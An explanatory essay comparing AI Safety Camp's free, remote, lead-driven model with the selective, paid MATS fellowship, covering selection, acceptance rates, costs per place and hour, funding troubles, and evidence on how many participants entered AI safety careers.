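# AI Safety Camp's low-cost, open model compared with selective fellowships such as MATS

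## How AI Safety Camp and MATS choose and support people

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of its work is technical, such as studying how models work internally, and some concerns law, policy or public campaigning. Newcomers often enter through short research programmes outside universities. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an online directory, calls mentored programmes of this kind the most common route into a research role for people outside the field.

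AI Safety Camp (AISC) is free, remote and part-time. For about three months a year, small teams work on projects that their leads have proposed. MATS, originally short for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", is a full-time, paid fellowship, mostly in Berkeley and London, that pairs a small number of selected fellows with established researchers. AISC is broadly the open programme and MATS the selective one, but AISC also turns people away, and the two differ in many ways besides how many people they admit.

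### How the camp came to rely on project leads

Linda Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics and later interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started AISC, and the first camp ran in 2018. Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of EA Netherlands, was organising it by the third edition, which met in a Spanish hotel. When COVID came, the organisers quickly moved the fourth camp online, as Ellen recalled in the discussion under AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for the 11th edition. The camp is online today, though Linsefors and Ellen have talked about restarting an in-person version if they had the money.

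Earlier editions relied on mentors. Holton and Yagudin's impact assessment, which the organisers commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, describes AISC as connecting interested people to a research mentor and forming teams around that connection. By the 9th edition, in 2024, the organisers had changed this approach. In its appeal for money to run the 10th, AI Safety Camp explained that it no longer wanted to compete with other programmes for scarce mentor time. It would look for thoughtful people who might one day become well-known researchers, and have them run projects now. The organisers had also spent more time reviewing applications to teams than on anything else, and reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills, whereas the person leading the project usually could.

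The change let a very small staff run a much larger camp. Holton and Yagudin count 32 team members in the fourth edition and 130 in the ninth, excluding leads. Including leads, the ninth had 159 participants and two staff, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*; the first eight editions together had 251 participants.

Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, had joined by August 2024, when *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch, 2024) called for proposals for the 10th edition. Linsefors then returned to research and stayed on as an adviser. Kralisch and Ellen ran the 11th edition, with Kralisch responsible for conceptual and technical research and Ellen for the "Stop/Pause AI" projects, which look for ways to halt or slow AI development.

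### One applicant's path through AISC

For its 11th edition, which ran from January to April 2026, AI Safety Camp asked for some research experience from people who wanted to lead research projects. One year of a PhD was enough, as was taking part in an earlier AI Safety Camp or a programme such as MATS, or an internship at an AI safety organisation. Leads could use someone else's idea if they understood it and cited whoever had it first. Leads of Stop/Pause projects instead needed experience overseeing that sort of work, or a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had it.

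If she sent in her proposal by 28 September, she was guaranteed at least one call with an organiser. The organiser whose ideas were closest to hers would work through the document with her, mostly in comments, and former leads might add their own. She had until 19 October to revise, and the organisers then judged only the revised version. Replying to a commenter on the 11th edition's fundraiser, Linsefors said one of the main criteria was a theory of impact that makes sense, meaning an account of how the project would reduce the danger from AI. Everyone who proposes a project gets this individual feedback, which Linsefors has called the biggest bottleneck in the system.

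Once the plans were ready, AI Safety Camp published all 27 and accepted applications to join the teams until 23 November 2025. The projects varied widely. Adrians Skapars proposed to find out when "probes", simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for worrying behaviour, stop working. Joel Christoph wanted to simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs. A YouTuber known as Dr Waku was starting a channel of short videos about losing control of AI.

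A newcomer with no project of her own applies to specific projects on the list, not to the camp in general, and each project's lead sets the requirements. She can apply to several projects but joins only one team, though AI Safety Camp noted for the previous edition that participants could help other teams informally. Skapars asked for minimal background knowledge. Dr Waku preferred people who had taken a course or read a little about AI safety, but welcomed applications from newer people. Not all applicants are students. Erik Leklem was leaving a US government career in national security when he joined Ananthi Al Ramiah's team, which was studying how the public might gain a say over the use of AI.

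The organisers provide a structure for recruitment, and the leads read the applications, interview applicants and choose their teams. In the 11th edition, the leads had until 21 December to do this, according to AI Safety Camp's published timetable. An opening weekend followed on 10 and 11 January. The teams worked from 12 January to 19 April and presented their results at a closing event in late April. Everyone, including the leads, commits at least 10 hours a week.

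The 12th edition is now partway through the same cycle. cleverhack's directory lists team applications as open from 13 to 29 November 2026, so on the usual calendar the leads are interviewing in December for a mid-January 2027 start. The selection of proposals may have changed, since AI Safety Camp said while raising money for this edition that it intended to examine the research assumptions behind proposals more rigorously before accepting them.

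### One applicant's path through MATS

MATS, known as SERI MATS in its early years, has grown faster. It now runs three fellowships a year, having added its first autumn cohort in 2026. The autumn programme lasted 10 weeks; the winter one, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, lasts 12, and so does the summer one that follows. By the time it advertised the winter cohort, MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. (It also has a salaried Residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own agendas, which is a separate scheme.)

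Suppose the same doctoral student had applied to MATS for winter 2027. She had to complete the first stage by 6 September 2026. It asked her to choose among seven broad tracks, from empirical research to biosecurity, and to supply an account of her background, some written answers, two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. If she got through and had chosen the empirical track, she next faced one or two standard assessments of her research taste and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours. She could then apply to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Mentors read the applications to their streams in October, often added interviews and tests of their own, and ranked the people they wanted. A final matching combined their rankings with hers, and offers went out in November.

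Much of this centralised selection process is new. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts of MATS data, each stream reviewed its own applicants until the summer 2026 cohort. So MATS has been centralising decisions while AISC was handing them to its leads. The analysis found that scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. All the application data combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. This is partly because mentors only rate people who were selected, and a test is less informative about a group who all did well on it. The screening may still be useful, since the analysis also found that applicants with the lowest combined scores hardly ever appeared in a mentor's ranking, even though most mentors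 were not bound by the score.

Fellows admitted to MATS work 40 hours a week and receive a stipend, housing and meals. MATS allows 20-hour weeks or remote participation case by case. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more contact on Slack. Each fellow also has a research manager from MATS's staff, who usually meets them weekly to help with strategy and get the project moving when it stalls. How much say fellows have over their projects depends on the stream. Mentors from Anthropic pitch projects at the start, and fellows try them out for about a week before stating their preferences. Other mentors assign a direction. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium.

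MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months after the main program, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of applicants. Of the 98 fellows in one recent cohort, including any who did not apply, MATS reported that 75 were continuing. AISC has no equivalent, though a lead can propose a follow-up project for the next edition.

### A lead is not a junior mentor

An AISC project lead has a different job from a MATS mentor. A MATS mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises someone else's work. One biosecurity mentor for autumn 2026 offered two half-hour meetings a week for high-level guidance and warned that they would not debug code. An AISC lead comes up with the project, picks the team, and then does the research with them. The camp requires leads to be active participants.

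A newcomer at AISC may therefore see much more of her lead than a MATS fellow sees of her mentor, but the lead may not have led a project before. Senior researchers are welcome to lead, but the organisers chose to keep the minimum requirements low. Tristan Williams, who led a project in the 9th edition, commented on the 11th edition's fundraiser that he probably lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR, another part-time mentoring programme, and that AISC had judged him largely on his idea.

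### What the acceptance rates count

Open access means that anyone can apply and the formal requirements are light, but not every proposal is accepted. For the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp reported that Kralisch gave feedback on 31 research proposals and accepted 19, and that Ellen also took on 10 Stop/Pause projects. The public list has 27 projects rather than 29, so two presumably did not go ahead. Kralisch seems to have been stricter than Linsefors and Ellen, who, working as volunteers for the 9th edition, rejected only a third of the Stop/Pause proposals and a fifth of the rest. They listed insufficient selectivity among the ways the camp might fail.

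The acceptance rate for team members is harder to estimate. The camp received 229 team applications for 2022, 219 for 2023 and 222 for 2024. The 2024 edition had 130 team members, which suggests that nearly three in five applicants got in. The 10th edition then received 405 applications for its 32 projects. If teams stayed the same size, it had about 145 places, and the acceptance rate fell to a little over a third. These rates are only estimates, and the camp's counts are slightly inconsistent. It described 405 as a rise of 65%, which implies about 245 applications the year before, not 222.

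| Programme and round | Share admitted | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| AISC leads, 11th edition | 61% | Research proposals accepted, out of all those Kralisch reviewed |
| AISC teams, 9th edition | about 59% | Team members, out of team applications |
| AISC teams, 10th edition | about 36% (estimate) | Likely places, out of applications |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 5% | Offers, out of everyone who applied |
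| MATS, summer 2026, mentor stage | about 20% | Offers, out of those whom mentors could consider |

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is about 7% if only people who completed every stage of the application are counted. MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them. In summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection*, about 2,200 people applied, some 600 reached the mentor stage, and about 120 received offers, which is consistent with that range.

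An AISC team application is probably best compared with the one-in-five figure for the mentor stage, because that is when a particular researcher chooses people for particular work. AISC has no central test before that choice. It still looks lenient for a part-time remote programme, since cleverhack's directory, drawing on a LessWrong guide from May 2026, gives an acceptance rate closer to 20% for such programmes.

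### Differences that come bundled

The two programmes differ in more than their admission bar. An AISC participant works from home, can keep a job or continue a degree, is usually unpaid, and answers to a lead who may be a few years into research. A MATS fellow moves to Berkeley or London, is paid, and has the support of an established researcher and a manager. AISC requires at least 140 hours over fourteen weeks, while MATS takes 480 hours over twelve weeks, before any extension.

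These differences also affect who applies. A parent in Nairobi with a day job might be as able as any MATS fellow but never apply. So if MATS fellows go on to do more research than AISC participants, stricter selection could explain it, but so could the extra 340 hours, their mentors' contacts, or not having to earn a living elsewhere during the program. The two groups also overlap, since AISC accepts a completed MATS fellowship as sufficient qualification to lead a project.

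## What the open model costs and why its organisers defend it

AISC is much cheaper per person than MATS, largely because it pays for little. The size of the gap depends on whether one measures cost per place or per hour of work, and whether one includes what participants give up to take part.

### The price of a place

In December 2023 AI Safety Camp published two possible budgets for its 10th edition. The cheaper one was $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two organisers $7,000 a month each for four months. They would get the projects started and then leave the teams to continue on their own, and nobody would receive a stipend. The fuller budget, $313,000, would pay three organisers for six months and set aside $185,000 for stipends, at $1,500 per lead and $1,000 per team member. The camp had about 150 participants at the time, so the first budget was roughly $390 per person. The second assumed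 about 160 participants, or roughly $1,960 per person.

Actual spending fell between the two. Ellen reported that the 10th edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 in stipends for leads and people on low incomes. If its 32 teams were as large as the previous year's, the edition cost about $1,100 a person.

For summer 2026 MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, a total of $27,000 before housing, meals, travel or staff. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. This is a marginal cost, so it may leave out staff and offices MATS would have to pay for anyway. The offer for winter 2027 is larger, at $6,400 a month plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. A fellow who used the whole allowance would cost about $60,000 for those two items. Fellows who stay for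 the extension get another $7,680 a month.

Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in both programmes and now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed in January 2024 that AISC was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. He was commenting on AISC's warning that it might close, and said he had done no research on the costs. One of the organisers took him to mean cost per participant, and compared $600 to $3,000 at AISC with a guess of $50,000 at MATS. The MATS guess was probably too high, since MATS had put its cost at about $35,000 per scholar in 2023, when it had 60 scholars, and Kidd was still quoting $35,000 in late 2024. At $35,000, MATS cost between 18 and 90 times as much per participant as AISC, depending on which of the two AISC budgets is used, so Hobbhahn's guess of 50 was fair. The ratio is nearer 37 with the latest figures for both programmes. His number is too high for total costs,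 though, since 60 scholars at $35,000 cost between 7 and 36 times as much as an entire camp.

### Hours, and who pays for them

Dividing by the hours each programme requires, 140 for AISC and 480 for MATS, closes much of the gap.

| Programme and budget | Per person | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AISC, 2023 budget without stipends | $390 | $3 |
| AISC, 10th edition as run | about $1,100 | $8 |
| AISC, 2023 budget with stipends | $1,960 | $14 |
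| MATS, summer 2026, stipend and computing only | $27,000 | $56 |
| MATS, one additional fellow in 2026 | $40,800 | $85 |

(Counting the camp as twelve weeks, or 120 hours, raises the top AISC figure to $16 an hour.) MATS's stipend and computing cost about 14 times as much per person as AISC with stipends, but only four times as much per hour.

These figures treat AISC participants' time as free. MATS's stipend comes to about $31 an hour, and 140 hours at that rate are worth nearly $4,400, more than ten times what the cheaper AISC budget spends on each person. Including that time, an AISC place costs about $5,000, an eighth as much as a MATS place, and a little under half as much per hour. The adjustment may be too harsh, because many participants give up evenings rather than paid work and presumably enjoy some of it. A donor who only wants to know how much a grant will fund can also reasonably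 ignore it. Still, much of AISC's lower cost comes from participants working unpaid, whereas MATS pays its fellows.

The organisers have borne some of the cost too. Linsefors and Ellen ran the 9th edition as volunteers. At the rate in their budget, four months of their work would have cost $56,000. They later received back pay, but had to go without the money until then.

### Running out of money

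AISC had received grants that came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Creditors might demand the grants back, so the organisers froze $255,000. In June 2023 they also had to freeze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator left. They had sent a short application to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, to replace the FTX money, but it failed. They had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another grantmaker, for the 9th edition, but it was earmarked for stipends.

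In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors (2024) wrote on 24 January that they had no savings left to run another edition unpaid. Five donors had offered $7,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, but would get it back unless the total reached $28,000. Lucius Bushnaq, an Apollo researcher who had entered the field through the 6th edition, had separately given €5,000. Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks, and the appeal eventually raised about $57,000 there, almost exactly the amount of the cheaper budget. Later in 2024, Ellen announced that the organisers had found money for back pay, the 10th edition's salaries and some stipends.

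Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, wrote on AI Safety Camp's Manifund page that he was pleased the money had come from many members of the community instead of one established funder. But two of the 24 donations, at $15,000 each, made up more than half of the $57,000. The next appeal, for the 11th edition, raised exactly the $40,000 that the organisers needed to run 25 projects, and $32,020 of that came from two gifts. Small donors helped keep the camp going, but it would have missed both targets without the largest gifts.

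SFF then offered to match donations, up to $110,000. It also granted $90,000 in the same 2025 round, according to *General support of AI Safety Camp*, a page in Longterm Wiki's online grants database. An early drive for matched donations raised $20,000. AI Safety Camp wanted $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its 12th edition, and up to $180,000 to allow longer planning and another organiser. In late January 2026 its Manifund page still showed nothing raised.

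The organisers do not seem to have published a final total for that appeal, but the donations listed on Ellen's Manifund account total $40,290, of which $40,000 came from a single gift. A later version of AI Safety Camp's appeal listed $50,000 of SFF's match as unused, down from $90,000, which is consistent with SFF having matched that gift. If so, the appeal raised about $80,000, well short of $126,000. SFF's outright grant could have covered the difference if the 11th edition had not used it up. Either way, the 12th edition has gone ahead.

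Ellen thinks that the 3rd and 4th editions, both run on very little money, were the worst, and that the camp would be better if the organisers could plan editions knowing they were funded. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave the camp $85,000 in 2021, but its managers have since announced on the EA Forum that they are closing it. By contrast, Kidd described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving, even while asking donors for more.

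### Why the organisers want an open camp

A part-time remote camp lets people find out whether the work suits them before they rearrange their lives, and it costs much less than finding out at MATS. Hobbhahn thought the low commitment was especially good for inexperienced people who wanted to test their fit. Another former participant wrote in the same discussion that AISC had helped them discover that policy research was wrong for them, while their research partner became a professional.

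Relying on project leads also spares the small pool of well-known researchers from which MATS draws its mentors. Linsefors argued in January 2024 that leading a project is much easier than general mentoring, and that the written plan and the lead's own work on the project largely make up for inexperience.

If she is right, only the organisers' time limits how far the camp can grow. For the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp estimated that another $30,000 would pay for a third organiser and ten more projects. That is $3,000 a project, or perhaps $500 for each additional participant before stipends, compared with Kidd's figure of $40,800 for an additional fellow. The estimate assumes that ten more good project leads would apply.

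The organisers' third argument is that the camp is a hedge for funders who do not know which approach will work. Linsefors thinks advanced AI can probably be made safe, while Ellen thinks this is impossible, which is why he runs the Stop/Pause projects. Linsefors accepted any project in her stream that had a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it might help and no large risk of harm. She believed there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution, and that the way to look for it was to let people follow their own ideas.

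Funding a mix of projects as a hedge is less attractive to donors who have already decided which kind of work they favour. When a commenter asked whether donors could fund only technical research, or only advocacy, Ellen was reluctant. He replied that more than half of the organisers' time went on communications and logistics for everyone, and that separate fundraising could cause conflict within the camp. The organisers later relented in part, letting donors of $5,000 or more choose an area while the camp was raising money for SFF's match. Two of those donors put $15,000 into Stop/Pause projects.

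The last argument is that closing the camp and reopening it later would cost more than keeping it running. By the 11th edition, the organisers accepted that AISC was no longer the only programme training newcomers, and that the field was now shorter of salaries and managers. They argued that governments and other institutions might soon hire many more people to work on AI risk, and that if the camp closed, its organisers would have left for other jobs by then. This seems right, but it mostly supports paying a small amount to keep the organisers available. By their own estimate, $15,000 and some money left over from earlier camps would have let the two of them take $18,000 each and support ten projects without running a full edition. The camp has also survived Linsefors's departure, which suggests that new organisers can learn the job, at least while someone remains to teach them.

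### Does the best talent go elsewhere?

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, responded to the closure warning on 25 January 2024. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning AISC down. He wrote that MATS had been improving for two years and was now more prestigious, and that people could also apply to Astra, another fellowship, or go straight to residencies at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He concluded that AISC was unlikely to attract the best people. He added that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few researchers produce most of the value. If so, a programme that misses those few could train many people and achieve little.

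Linsefors replied the same day, in the comments under her and Ellen's post. She agreed that AISC's participants were less talented on average, and said she would recommend MATS to anyone who could get in. But she argued that anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe both that only the top talent matters and that these programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. She suspected that the first belief was wrong, though she was not very sure, and called the second "kind of insane".

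The second premise is false, and MATS's own staff would presumably agree. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, a much higher share than now, Kidd wrote that many of those rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find better options. The selection data also provide some evidence. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, a companion analysis to *MATS fellow selection*, covers 14 applicants who reached the mentor stage by a special route tied to the CodeSignal test. Mentors ranked about 36% of them, compared with almost none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal way. The sample is tiny, but the main score seems to have missed some good people.

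However, a funder can accept all this and still turn AISC down. The people MATS misses may not apply to AISC, or may get little from it. An experienced engineer whom MATS has rejected might need a salary and a supervisor, which the camp does not provide. Some will try MATS again. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants in one recent round had applied before. A funder worried about missed talent could also pay MATS to take more people. The $189,000 spent on AISC's 10th edition would have paid for four or five more MATS places, which would also have gone to people MATS would otherwise have rejected. The case against AISC therefore requires only that a cheap, open programme finds and helps too few of the missed people to be the best use of the money. That is a much weaker claim than Linsefors's second premise, and Kwa had not claimed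 that MATS's selection was perfect.

The low price makes that weaker claim harder to defend. Another participant from 2021 commented that AISC would still seem worth running to someone who gave 80% probability to the view that only top talent matters and 20% to the view that involving a wider range of people matters. If AISC is worthless under the first view and MATS is equally valuable under both, AISC must do five times as much good per dollar as MATS under the second view to match it overall. At the 10th edition's cost, an AISC place must therefore do about a seventh as much good as a MATS place under that view. It would do so if an hour at AISC were worth roughly half an hour at MATS. That would be difficult for a camp without established mentors, but it does not seem out of reach.

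Linsefors also pointed out that some AISC participants later get into MATS, which she took as proof that the camp supports people whom MATS does not yet recognise. These people might equally have got into MATS without the camp. But she also mentioned, in passing, a better argument, that some people cannot take the time off to attend MATS at all. This argument would hold even if MATS made no mistakes in selecting people, though it depends on ten hours a week on AISC being enough to start such a person on a new career.

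## What participants went on to do

The main evidence on AISC is an assessment by Holton and Yagudin, who estimated in January 2024 that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the MATS figure does not exclude alumni who would have entered the field anyway.

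### Who changed course after AISC

Sam Holton, who led the work, drew on a survey of people from every edition, which received 24 replies, about one for every ten participants. He and his colleagues also looked up the careers of 101 people from the 4th, 5th and 6th editions. Those editions were all online, and enough time had passed for later publications to appear.

Of the 101, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work that grew out of their camp project. Holton excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course after attending AISC. He thought Fabien Roger, by then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, was fairly typical of the eight. Alex Mallen, of the open research group EleutherAI, seemed to him to have had the most impact.

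The survey gave a higher rate. Four of the 24 respondents said AISC had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A later passage counts five. Another eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer surveys about it, so Holton also calculated the rate assuming AISC had not been pivotal for anyone who didn't reply. This gives 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. The true rate could be lower still if any of the four overstated AISC's influence.

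Holton settled on an estimate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence in that range. He had expected almost everyone to be on their way into the field already, and was surprised to find clear exceptions.

### The cost of a new researcher

Holton estimated the cost per new researcher from AISC's proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, assuming 100 participants. The first two rows below are his, and the third applies the same arithmetic to the 1.6% rate.

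| Share of participants converted | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | about $38,000 | about $188,000 |

Holton's assumptions give a range of $6,000 to $60,000, but the assessment's summary quotes only the two middle estimates, $12,000 (the cheap camp with the low conversion rate) and $30,000 (the expensive camp with the high rate). Those pairings would make sense if the extra money doubled the number of people who changed careers, but Holton gave no evidence that it would.

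AISC's later spending falls within that range. The 10th edition cost about $1,100 a person, or $11,000–22,000 per new researcher at Holton's rates of 5–10% and about $69,000 at 1.6%. Counting participants' unpaid hours brings the cost to roughly $5,000 a place, or $50,000–100,000 per new researcher at his rates. For comparison, he found that LTFF grants for people building up their skills averaged $53,000 a year.

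One commenter asked how AISC compared with programmes that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had assessed in "quality-adjusted researcher-years", which weight a year of work by its quality and relevance. Holton assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would supply ten such years, which gives 333 per million dollars. Joel Becker replied on 25 January 2024 that this was much too optimistic. The Center's model discounts future work by 20% a year, so ten years count as about 4.5 (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), and even an endless career would count as only five. It also counts a research engineer's work as a tenth of a research scientist's.

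Holton accepted the correction. He assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, ignored the engineers, and got 333 × 0.45 × ½, or about 75, less than a quarter of his first answer. He added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve the new figure. The revised estimate still depends on everyone staying for ten years.

### How far to trust the 5–10%

Eight people out of 101 is so few that sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

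Publications are also a rough guide to who has joined the field. They miss people who went into policy, campaigning or engineering without publishing, and the 21 could include people who wrote about AI but not its safety. Removing people with research experience would exclude a machine-learning researcher who switched to safety after the camp, even though she had newly joined the field, and could still leave in a student who would have published two years later anyway.

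A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group, since Holton did not follow the people those editions turned away. If 5% of them also started publishing on AI safety, most of AISC's apparent effect would disappear, but if none did, his estimate would look much stronger.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected on 24 January 2024 that the camp's editions differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the data from the three online editions most. But the estimate combined their conversion rate with budgets for the newer format, in which less experienced people lead the projects. Nobody has yet measured conversion under that format.

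The study also had a conflict of interest, which Arb disclosed. The camp's organisers paid $10,000 for the study, and Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are AISC alumni. Leech was one of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as a typical researcher produced by AISC. Ellen said Holton had no connection with the camp, but advised readers to treat the report with some scepticism. Holton published the unflattering numbers as well as the flattering ones, so the conflict seems a smaller problem than the lack of a comparison group.

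### What alumni say about the camp

Interviews with participants make a high conversion rate look less likely. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), Charlie Steiner interviewed a sample of participants and mentors from editions before 2022. He met people who had already spent "a year or three" thinking about AI alignment and wanted to try something more serious. He had expected the camp's main value to be helping people prove their ability to employers, but after the interviews he attributed 30% of the value to that, 35% to testing whether the work suited them, and 15% to the research itself. Some had learned that alignment research was not for them, which he counted as a success.

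Ellen said the weights matched his impression of the first five editions, and Linsefors later commented that Steiner's description fitted her view. If they are right, many participants were going to try AI safety work anyway, and the camp mostly helped them do it sooner or decide against it. Holton's survey is consistent with this, in that twice as many people reported a nudge as reported a turning point.

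Participants seem to like the camp. In its December 2023 appeal, AI Safety Camp told donors that it had ranked first for average usefulness in a survey of alignment resources by Daniel Filan, who hosts an alignment podcast. It scored 3.4 out of 4. But people rated only the resources they had used, so the score reflects the opinions of those who got into the camp and chose to answer. Linsefors mentioned one participant who regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

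The organisers do not seem to have published a breakdown of participants by country or profession. For the 10th edition, AI Safety Camp set aside up to $28,000 for team members in low-income countries, at $1,000 each, which suggests at most 28 people, or about a fifth of team members. Occupations are harder to estimate. One commenter under Steiner's post was a 61-year-old novelist who had joined a team designing a role-playing game about alignment. He expected to use what he had learned in his next book, an outcome that would not appear in a count of research papers.

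### Papers, jobs and grants

Kwa raised the lack of papers in his comment of 25 January 2024 under the post by Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors. All but two of the papers AISC listed were from 2021 or earlier, and those two appeared in a second-tier journal and at a workshop. Kwa thought this was a weak result for a camp that he said had just had 52 participants. He also objected to counting researchers. He thought impact was heavy-tailed, so he would rather have added up the research that alumni go on to do, but he had no time to try.

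Linsefors replied that the list covered only direct outputs of camp projects, and that most of the camp's value came from training. She gave Hobbhahn's later publications as an example. Kwa then edited his comment to point readers to her reply. A former participant added that the list had only eight papers in total, so the rate had not obviously fallen. These are fair answers to the complaint about papers. It would be strange to expect conference papers from a three-month, part-time project, and Holton's method at least covers what people published later.

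The heavy-tail objection is harder to answer. Holton considered Lucius Bushnaq the most impactful of the survey respondents who called AISC pivotal, but counted him as one researcher like any other. Linsefors agreed that it would be "a major strike against AISC" if the camp had no very successful alumni, and said it had some. She was less sure that they had needed the camp. Bushnaq said that four of the six people on his team at Apollo had attended AISC, and thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without it. His assessment is better evidence of the camp's effect than a list of jobs, but it is still one person's guess about what he would have done otherwise.

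Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report, which does not seem to have appeared. In May 2026, Holton's LessWrong author page showed only the first assessment, by Holton and Yagudin.

The organisers' own records are longer but are weak evidence of the camp's effect on careers. While raising money for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp listed 29 jobs, at least 16 founders of organisations, and a dozen internships, scholarships and contracts. That is about one position for every seven people in the first nine editions, if nobody appears twice. The organisers said these were only the positions they knew about. They also considered jobs at OpenAI net negative and were seriously concerned about jobs at the other leading AI companies, so not every entry is a success by their own standards.

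The same appeal listed $1.4 million in grants to projects that had begun at AISC, up from roughly $600,000 when Holton wrote. Four projects received about 92% of the money. The largest share, $594,000, went to a project on policy proposals for high-risk AI. This concentration fits Kwa's view that results are heavy-tailed. However, grants reflect what funders hoped projects would achieve, and the money is also a cost to the field.

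The published results of AI Safety Camp's 10th edition, which ran in early 2025, are mixed. One team found that larger language models revise their beliefs more consistently when given evidence. Another submitted a paper to AAAI, a large AI conference, on the surprisingly important role of punctuation inside some models. A third started from scratch and made a workshop submission on detecting deception about six weeks later. But a team of 23 people studying how models process numerical data had only preliminary results, and another team got stuck while training one of its tools. This seems respectable for people working ten hours a week, but it doesn't show whether they will still be in the field in 2030.

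### Where MATS alumni are now

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, up to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those respondents, 49% were employed or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. During or after the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong.

If none of the 54% who didn't answer the survey worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them did, about 90%. The true share is probably well above 36%, because people ignore surveys for many reasons, but the MATS figure warrants as much caution as AISC's.

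MATS did ask participants what difference the programme had made, though mainly to their publications. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months. The 78% figure is weak evidence of the programme's effect because it includes people who answered only "possibly". One person thought they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether that was a good thing.

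In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It had trained 446 fellows by then. It did not explain how it had classified alumni. A manual count of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, gave a similar proportion working in AI safety, but its compiler had judged by eye who did. He also estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

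A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, adds little to the 80% figure until someone explains its inconsistencies, although it looks more detailed. It appears on a companion page to the unsigned *MATS fellow selection*. The site reads like an internal MATS document, but MATS does not appear to link to it, so its origin is unconfirmed. The page describes 123 replies to an opt-in MATS survey, and its analysis covers 106 of them. Its table implies that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three-quarters would have to be in both groups. The written summary gives 50–80% or more for safety organisations. The summary also lists professional connections as the benefit alumni named most, but the table puts skills first, with 32 mentions to 24 for connections.

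### Why 80% and 5–10% do not compare

MATS reports how many of its alumni work in AI safety, while Holton estimates how many AISC participants do so because of the program. If 80 of 100 fellows end up in AI safety and 70 of them would have done so without the fellowship, the fellowship converted 10%, which is the top of Holton's range for AISC. If only 20 would have done so anyway, the same 80% outcome would mean that it converted 60%.

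MATS also admits people who are already likely to succeed. Kidd says it mainly speeds up people who might enter the field anyway. If so, even a perfect estimate of conversion would miss most of its effect. The programme has become more selective since the alumni in the 2024 survey applied, so a high share of later fellows in AI safety jobs could partly reflect whom it admitted.

AISC's most comparable figure to MATS's 78% comes from Holton's survey, where 17 of 24 people (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. I would not conclude that the two programs' results are nearly equal, because a side project is much less than a job and only a tenth of AISC participants replied.

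The two programs can still be compared, cautiously, on conversion alone. An additional MATS fellow costs $40,800, so MATS would pay at least that much per new researcher even if every fellow were a convert. AISC's 10th edition would have cost less than that per convert at either end of Holton's range. At the 1.6% rate, AISC would cost about $69,000 per convert, which MATS would match by converting about 60% of its fellows. These figures don't account for how good the researchers are or how much sooner they start.

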